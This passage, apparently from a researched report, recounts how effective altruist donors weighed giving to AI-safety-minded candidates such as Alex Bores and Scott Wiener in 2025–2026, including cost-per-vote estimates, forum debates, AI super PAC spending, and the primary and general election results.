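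Neyman estimated that $7,000 would raise Bores's chance of winning by about 0.07 percentage points. He tripled this to roughly 0.2 points, assuming the donor would also support similar candidates in future. He also estimated a 50% chance that an administration, now or after 2028, would discriminate based on donations, and a 20% chance that it would then reject a technical applicant for that reason. Together these give a 10% chance of losing the job. The expected loss is therefore 10% of *p* × *r*, which equals the 0.2% gain when *p* × *r* is 2%. For governance jobs he doubled the 20% to 40%, which halves the break-even value of *p* × *r* to 1%.

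Suppose a technical researcher has a 10% chance of seeking a federal job and would do 3% as much good there as Bores would if elected. Then *p* × *r* is 0.3%, well below the limit, and the researcher should donate. A governance researcher with the same *r* but a 50% chance of seeking one reaches 1.5%, which is over the limit, and should not donate.

Because *r* compares the donor with Bores, it is higher if Neyman overrated Bores. If Bores would do only a tenth as much good as Neyman thought, the technical researcher's *r* rises to 30%, *p* × *r* rises to 3%, and the donation is no longer worth the risk.

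Small donations are harder to justify under the same rule, since they help the candidate less but can still lose the donor a job. For a $500 donation the technical limit falls to about 0.14%, so even the researcher in the example should not donate. Filan suggested a minimum of about $100, and the guide's author told people planning to give less than $500 a year not to bother. Commenters on Filan's post pointed out that some people risk little by donating, such as those who have already given to the same party and those who could not bear to work for the other one.

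Giving through a social welfare group avoids the exposure, but the guide's author thought it was usually less than a fifth as effective at supporting a candidate. Donating through another person to hide the source is illegal.

### "Nobody cares"

Marcus Abramovitch thought these worries were paranoid. He commented on Neyman's post the day it appeared, writing that nobody looks up other people's donations, that a donor could easily defend supporting one of the few politicians who took AI risk seriously, and that people forget. His example of forgetting was JD Vance, who had once called Trump an idiot and later became his vice president.

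The user Dicentra replied the same day that the first point was false and was irresponsible advice for anyone who might enter government. People working in government had told Dicentra that the administration was illegally checking for support of Democrats. Dicentra had also looked up people's donations out of interest, though not for hiring. The Vance example is also weak, because a prominent politician who publicly changes sides has far more to offer a president than an unknown applicant.

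On 29 October Abramovitch retreated on the first point "by maybe 20% or so". He now stressed that people overestimate their chances of moving into government, especially within three years. That argument is better and fits Neyman's formula, where a low *p* favours donating, but it has little force for someone who is already applying.

In May, Abramovitch had argued in a comment on Filan's post that effective altruists should mostly stay out of political giving. He cited ChatGPT's summary of a study of House races, which found that doubling a campaign's spending improved its chance of winning by about 4.5%. For a $3 million campaign, that is nearly $700,000 per percentage point, at least six times Neyman's figure for Bores. But he had been more favourable to primaries and to candidates of unusual integrity, and in October he agreed with nearly all of Neyman's reasons for donating.

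### Why hard money appealed to small donors

The blogger Scott Alexander also urged readers to support Bores on 20 October 2025, as part of a larger argument about money in politics. He had long wondered why Americans spent so little on elections (about $5 billion in 2018, compared with $12 billion on almonds). In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, raised $260 million. It spent $10 million of that against Katie Porter, a critic of the industry who ran for the Senate in California and came third. Alexander admitted that she might have lost anyway, but thought her defeat had frightened other politicians. He expected Leading the Future, which started with $200 million, to do the same to anyone who supported AI regulation.

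Alexander saw hard money as the best answer. One billionaire can fund a super PAC, but raising a lot of hard money takes many people who can each afford thousands of dollars. He thought the pro-Israel group AIPAC owed much of its influence to such donors, and that effective altruism had them too. A thousand people giving $7,000 each would raise $7 million. He also hoped that visible donations to Bores would make other legislators less afraid of the industry.

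The sums are less unequal than they look because candidates pay less for advertising than super PACs do. Federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rate in the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election. Super PACs often pay 3 to 10 times as much for comparable slots, according to *There's a role for small EA donors in campaign finance*. Even if super PACs paid 10 times as much, $7 million of hard money would buy the same airtime as $70 million from a super PAC, about a third of Leading the Future's initial fund. Small donors could therefore compete in only a few races.

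The blogger Ozy made a more partisan case on the EA Forum in late 2025, and updated it in *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* (2026). Ozy wanted Democrats to win mainly to protect American democracy and restore foreign aid, with AI as a further reason. Unlike Neyman, Ozy did not try to estimate what a vote costs, writing that nobody really knows. Ozy also argued that hard money is useful in a safe seat because parties expect their members to raise money for colleagues in close races, and members who want powerful committee posts have to raise more. Giving the maximum to every candidate on the list cost $64,000, and the same limit applied to Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire who provides more than half of effective altruist funding.

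That limit persuaded Jeff Kaufman, a longtime effective altruist donor. He and his wife Julia had given to Flynn in 2022, and afterwards he wanted evidence that local voters liked a candidate. Bores had already won elections to the state legislature. Kaufman read Neyman's analysis, spoke briefly with Bores and donated, then gave to several other candidates. On 6 June 2026, he wrote in *Coming Around To Political Donations* that political donations should become his main form of giving.

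Kaufman reasoned that most charitable money cannot legally go to candidates. Very rich donors face the same contribution limits as everyone else, and much of the other money is in donor-advised funds, accounts that can pay out only to charities. He expected this to include a lot of the money that employees of the AI company Anthropic would give away. (Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reported that some of them were also giving directly to campaigns.) An individual's spare $7,000 was therefore unusually hard to replace. Kaufman found the change "kind of depressing" because it took him further from helping the world's poorest people. Although small donors' money is scarce for these reasons, a donation is worthwhile only if the candidate is good.

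### The working group and the other candidates

On 21 November 2025 Neyman announced that he, Zach Stein-Perlman and a few others were evaluating donation opportunities in their spare time. According to Neyman's *My working group on the best donation opportunities* (2025), existing organisations moved too slowly for urgent appeals and avoided recommending candidates, partly for legal reasons. The group was writing a guide to the best uses of money for the long-term future. The main categories were campaigns, educating decision-makers about AI risk, and getting competent and wise people into important positions. Neyman invited people who gave away at least $30,000 a year to email him for advice.

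Stein-Perlman described the group's standards around March 2026 in *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities*. To make the future 1% better, the group would give up to $700 million in political donations or up to $3 billion to charities. The last political dollar therefore had to do about four times as much good as the last charitable dollar. That ratio is far below Neyman's 25, but Stein-Perlman thought each donor's first $50,000 or so of political giving a year was worth much more, because it could go to candidates whose donations are capped. He suggested giving $7,000 to Bores, then saving $5,000 for surprises, then giving $7,000 to Wiener.

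Most of the public recommendations beyond Bores and Wiener came from Ozy, and nearly all were for Democrats. The 2025 list added Zach Wahls, a Democrat running for the Senate in Iowa, because an AI policy contact said he was interested in AI safety. By July 2026 Ozy's first choice was Manny Rutinel, a Democrat in Colorado's 8th district who had supported whistleblower protections for AI workers and better treatment of farm animals. Ozy recommended Wiener only to people who prioritised AI safety, since San Francisco would elect a Democrat regardless.

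Ozy took the other names from the political newsletter Slow Boring, and chose them to help Democrats win the House and Senate:

- **Texas:** Bobby Pulido and Johnny Garcia
- **Iowa:** Josh Turek and Lindsay James
- **Alaska:** Mary Peltola and Bill Hill
- **North Carolina:** Don Davis
- **Florida:** Bale Dalton

Five more candidates were running for state offices that could affect how states draw their congressional districts. Ozy named no Republicans, but told Republican readers to ask the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, for suggestions.

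### Polarisation, pressure and private advice

The worry about politicising AI safety came up again under Ozy's 2025 post, where one commenter noted that every candidate with a major focus on the subject was a Democrat. The commenter was unsure how serious this was. Kaufman replied that he judged candidates by what they would do in office, and that most of them had turned out to be Democrats. Neyman had written in October that a Republican champion of AI safety could be an amazing opportunity even if less committed, but he knew of none likely to run in 2026. The career guide's author suggested that each donor choose one party, so that both parties would get some money.

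Republicans to support were hard to find. One reader looked up Senator Mike Rounds and found he had mentioned the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons, but had also said America must lead in AI for the sake of its military. Bores and Wiener were at least running in safe Democratic seats, whereas most of Ozy's list was openly meant to defeat Republicans.

The launch-day appeals drew a different complaint. Under Stein-Perlman's post, a small donor described being pushed, late on a campaign's first day, to get someone else to give more. The person pushing already knew that fundraising had gone extremely well and that another donation was worth much less, but said so only afterwards. The donor kept giving but trusted the recommendations less. That person was neither Neyman nor Stein-Perlman. Stein-Perlman replied that the group usually set a target and stopped recommending a candidate once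 donors had met it. Sometimes it collected pledges first and asked only some of the donors to pay. Neyman added that politicians never say they have enough money, "but we do". Another reader asked why he had never said that Bores and Wiener had enough, and he answered that they were still his first and second choices. Setting targets prevents overfunding, but donors can still decide without knowing the latest total, as this one did.

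Readers also could not check much of the advice, because Neyman and his colleagues kept most of their recommendations private. When a commenter on Kaufman's post shared a form for receiving political recommendations, another reader asked why it had fields for a phone number and a professional reference. Stein-Perlman explained that most recommendations needed only a few donors, so the group told only a few people, and that it publicized the rare candidates who could use everyone's money. Neyman's test for prospective donors was whether they had liked his analysis of Bores. Donors could use that analysis to judge his reasoning, but not to check the facts behind a private recommendation.

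## 2026: the campaigns, the results and the forums' verdicts

Neyman had expected Bores to say little about AI during the campaign, because most voters cared more about other issues. That changed in November 2025, when Leading the Future named Bores its top target.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future wants light AI regulation and a single national law that would override state laws such as the RAISE Act. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, half the figure Scott Alexander had used. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The Brockmans gave as private individuals, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections,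 according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

By mid-February 2026 the group had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). An EA Forum appeal, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, complained that the advertisements never mentioned AI safety and attacked him for having worked at Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to the group's network, co-founded Palantir.

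Neyman thought the group was attacking Bores to frighten other legislators away from AI safety, not to make him lose. Bores was likely to lose anyway, and the group could then take credit for the defeat. Neyman thought the group was copying Fairshake's campaign against Katie Porter. His contacts in Washington said the strategy was working and that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions.

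One reader pointed out that this strategy depends on politicians and their advisers misjudging the money's effect, although they have every reason to judge it correctly. The reader suggested telling prominent commentators that the attacks had helped Bores. Someone replied that attack ads are unpleasant even for a candidate who loses no votes to them, which alone might deter a legislator with only a mild interest in AI.

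### Neyman's April update

In April 2026, two months before the primary, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30% in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. The new estimate matched the prediction markets. He gave Lasher a 55% chance and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, 15%. Neyman thought the attacks had improved Bores's chances by bringing him favourable national coverage. By early June, Bores's chance on the prediction site Manifold was 42%, as Kaufman noted in *Coming Around To Political Donations*.

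By April, however, Neyman thought a donation would do much less. In October, he had estimated that $3,500 would win about 12 votes, at $300 each, and raise Bores's chance of winning by about 0.04 percentage points. He now expected it to win five votes, at $700 each, and add a little over 0.01 points.

Much of the drop came from timing. No more fundraising reports were due before the primary, so donations no longer had the extra value of launch-day money, which Neyman had put at a factor of 2.5. The race had stayed close, so a few votes were more likely to decide it, which raised the value of a donation by a factor of about 1.5. But Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups were spending far more, so each extra dollar bought less. For these reasons, and because he had become slightly more sceptical of campaign spending in general, Neyman lowered his estimate by another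 factor of about 2.5. Together, the three adjustments reduce the estimate from 0.04 to about 0.01.

A percentage point therefore cost somewhat under $350,000, about four times the launch-day price. If electing Bores would still reduce existential risk by two basis points, that comes to roughly $17 million per basis point, which is cheaper than Lintz's $25 million for Harris, but no longer five times cheaper.

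Neyman now thought electing Bores would do more good than he had estimated in October, though he gave no new number. He thought a win would make Leading the Future look like a "paper tiger" and embolden other legislators. The publicity would also make House Democrats more likely to treat Bores as their expert on AI and improve his chances of reaching higher office. Neyman admitted that legislators would be wrong to draw very different lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss, but expected them to do so.

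He also guessed that volunteers would need 5 to 10 hours of phoning voters or knocking on doors to win one vote. If donations cost $700 a vote, people who valued their time at less than about $100 an hour should volunteer instead. Talking to friends who lived in the district might win a vote an hour.

The lower figures are relevant to whether recommenders should say when a campaign has enough money. The reader who had asked Neyman about this thought a follow-up would be useful but not obligatory, and preferred an appeal without a follow-up to no appeal. Neyman had answered only that Bores and Wiener were still his top choices. But a revised estimate like the one in April is more useful to a donor than a ranking.

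### Who paid for the campaigns

Nobody appears to have published how much money the forum posts raised. Bores's campaign may know, because Neyman asked readers to donate through a special link. Transformer found that staff at several organisations close to effective altruism, including Neyman's employer, were among the donors to Bores and Wiener. But federal records, which list donors' employers, don't show what persuaded them to give.

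The best count is for Anthropic employees, who had made 302 donations to political campaigns, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's analysis of FEC data. Bores received $186,000 and Wiener more than $110,000. Some of these donors probably read the forums, but others may have known the candidates' bills from their work. Even if the posts had inspired all of the $186,000, they would have brought in less than a sixth of what Bores raised on his first day.

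Anthropic itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, a social welfare organisation that supports AI safeguards and funds a network of super PACs. Anthropic barred the group from using this money to influence federal elections. Transformer concluded that at least $5.5 million the group had passed to its super PACs came from other donors, whom the group does not name. Six people had also given to the super PACs directly and publicly. The largest was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 and said he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. The press often accurately called the network "Anthropic-backed", but Anthropic's $20 million was not supposed to pay for advertisements about Bores.

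At the time, Transformer contrasted this secrecy with Leading the Future, which disclosed all its donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept reported in October that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

Press totals for AI money in the Bores race range from about $21 million to $27 million, mainly because they cover different groups. The Intercept counted $21.3 million in FEC records, but only for Leading the Future and the Public First network. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* also uses FEC data but includes other pro-safety super PACs, for a total of $27.41 million. Of that, $19.26 million supported Bores and $8.15 million opposed him. DREAM NYC, one of the other pro-safety super PACs, supported Bores and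 started with $50,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee. A government accountability group thought DREAM NYC's ties to the campaign were close enough to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

Neither total includes hard money or the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent supporting Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. With the $10 million added, these groups spent about $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for Lasher, so outside money did not simply overwhelm Bores. His opponents also used the support he received to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires.

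Some forum readers wanted richer donors to do more. One suggested that Coefficient Giving, the largest effective altruist funder, give $1 million to Bores, partly to rebut critics who say AI safety advocates secretly serve the industry. Another reader pointed out that giving that much to a campaign is illegal and the money would have to go to a super PAC. The first reader then became less sure, since some of those critics liked Bores and might turn against him if Coefficient Giving supported him.

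### Bores loses to Lasher

Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026 with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. The margin was roughly four percentage points with 98% of vote scanners reporting (City & State, 2026). At the turnout of 90,000 Neyman had expected, that margin would be about 3,600 votes. At $700 each, those votes would have cost $2.5 million, or $3,500 from each of about 720 more donors. The true cost would probably have been higher, because each extra dollar buys less and outside spending kept growing after April.

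Observers disagreed about whether the AI industry had won. City & State listed OpenAI among the winners, and NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Axios did not think it was a simple case of super PAC money working. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But the backlash cannot explain his whole rise, because Bores also had months to become better known and $19 million of outside support.

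Leading the Future did not get a more sympathetic candidate either. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supported a moratorium on building data centres, and promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores. Forecasters had expected him to win, and Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg supported him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the pro-safety side had also failed, because it wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

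If Neyman was right about Leading the Future's aim, Lasher's views hardly mattered. The group needed other legislators to see that sponsoring a strong AI bill had brought Bores $8 million of attacks, and they did. What those legislators do next is a better test of whether the group succeeded. Axios gave one encouraging example from the same day. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign, won his race for the state Senate. However, far less was spent against him than against Bores.

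### Goodwill with Lasher

Neyman does not appear to have published a retrospective on the campaign, but other forum users discussed what had gone wrong. One LessWrong commenter was surprised to learn that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and wondered whether AI safety advocates had needlessly made an enemy of a possible ally. The commenter expected Lasher to remember who had helped him and who had made his race so hard.

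One commenter replied that co-sponsoring a bill shows little more than that a legislator supports it. The RAISE Act had 34 co-sponsors, but it was Bores who pushed it through. The commenter accepted that there was some loss of goodwill but thought that raising Bores's chance of winning from 5% to 30% mattered more than 100 times as much, since Lasher was unlikely to lead on AI anyway.

This is a reasonable way to judge the decision, because donors could not know that Bores would lose, but the numbers are generous. Neyman had put Bores's chances at 20% on his first day, and forum donors could take credit for only part of any later rise. The downside also depends on how Lasher reacts. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Another commenter took this as a sign that he had never been close to Leading the Future, but he was equally rebuffing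 the side that had supported Bores.

A commenter also noted that winners often court their opponents' supporters, though a representative of such a safe seat has less need to. The commenter was not sure whether it was better for advocates to approach both candidates before the race or to approach Lasher now that he has seen how much support a candidate focused on AI safety can attract.

### Whether to move away from progressives

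Another LessWrong user took socialist candidates' wins in several neighbouring New York primaries as a reason for effective altruists and rationalists to distance themselves from progressive politics as fast as possible. The user argued that AI safety was already becoming partisan and would do better as a cause of the traditional right, whose other policies would do less harm if fears about AI turned out to be wrong. The user cited a 2024 survey in which about 55% of alignment researchers and 80% of effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent.

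The user suggested backing moderate Democrats who worried about AI against sitting Republicans, instead of choosing between Democrats in Manhattan or San Francisco. The user admitted that rationalists and effective altruists mostly live in the wrong places to run for such seats, and that it was too late for 2026. Winning a vote also costs much more in a competitive general election than in a primary.

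Others read the same results differently. One commenter pointed out that candidates backed by Bernie Sanders had lost two House primaries, including Bores's, but won three others. The commenter thought these candidates might be useful allies for anyone who wanted the government to act against AI companies, and that it would be harder to persuade Democrats outside the left, many of whom take the industry's money.

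Someone who had talked to voters in the district said that Bores beat Lasher in the more progressive precincts but lost because Lasher's supporters turned out in greater numbers. If so, Bores would have lost votes in this race by moving away from progressives. Doing so might still make sense elsewhere, but a primary in one of the country's most Democratic districts is little evidence of how AI safety would fare as a conservative cause.

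### Ozy's list for the general election

With Bores out of the race, Ozy's July recommendations were mostly for general elections. Ozy thought AI safety donors' money would be particularly effective in Wiener's race against another Democrat, because persuading Democrats to choose between two Democrats is much cheaper than persuading Republicans to vote for a Democrat.

The five candidates for state office were Anita Earls for the North Carolina Supreme Court, Keisha Lance Bottoms for governor of Georgia, and three state legislative candidates in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Ozy opposes gerrymandering but thought Democrats could not get fair maps while only Republicans did it, and accepted that some donors would refuse to support this.

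Ozy also argued that if artificial general intelligence arrived by about 2030, the Trump administration would write many of the rules for it, with advice from Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's main funders. Ozy found even a 5% chance of this frightening, and thought people able and willing to take political jobs in that administration should probably do so, because they might make AI policy "somewhat saner". Ozy also advised donors to tell candidates which issue had led them to give, according to *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)*.

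### The November elections

Wiener, the author of SB 53, won his seat in Congress in November. His opponent, Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, conceded the day after the election, when he led by 55.5% to 44.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Pelosi had endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Neyman had given Wiener a 45% chance of winning if Pelosi retired. The result does not show that donations from forum readers made the difference.

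Nationally, the industry's super PACs did badly. AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, according to Stan. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost, including those backed by Public First. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

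White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a declared winner, spending $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. These figures mainly reflect crypto spending. Crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). White also warned that super PACs can inflate their success rates by supporting candidates who are certain to win.

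Leading the Future's general election spending was a limited test of its power for the same reason. According to Stan, it spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. The Intercept reported in Bot Mutiny that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The two main networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than 40% of it for or against Bores.

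*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that anger at AI did help Democrats, but that much of it was about data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. AI as a whole was still a minor issue for most people earlier in the year. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cited in June, it had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked 29th out of 39.
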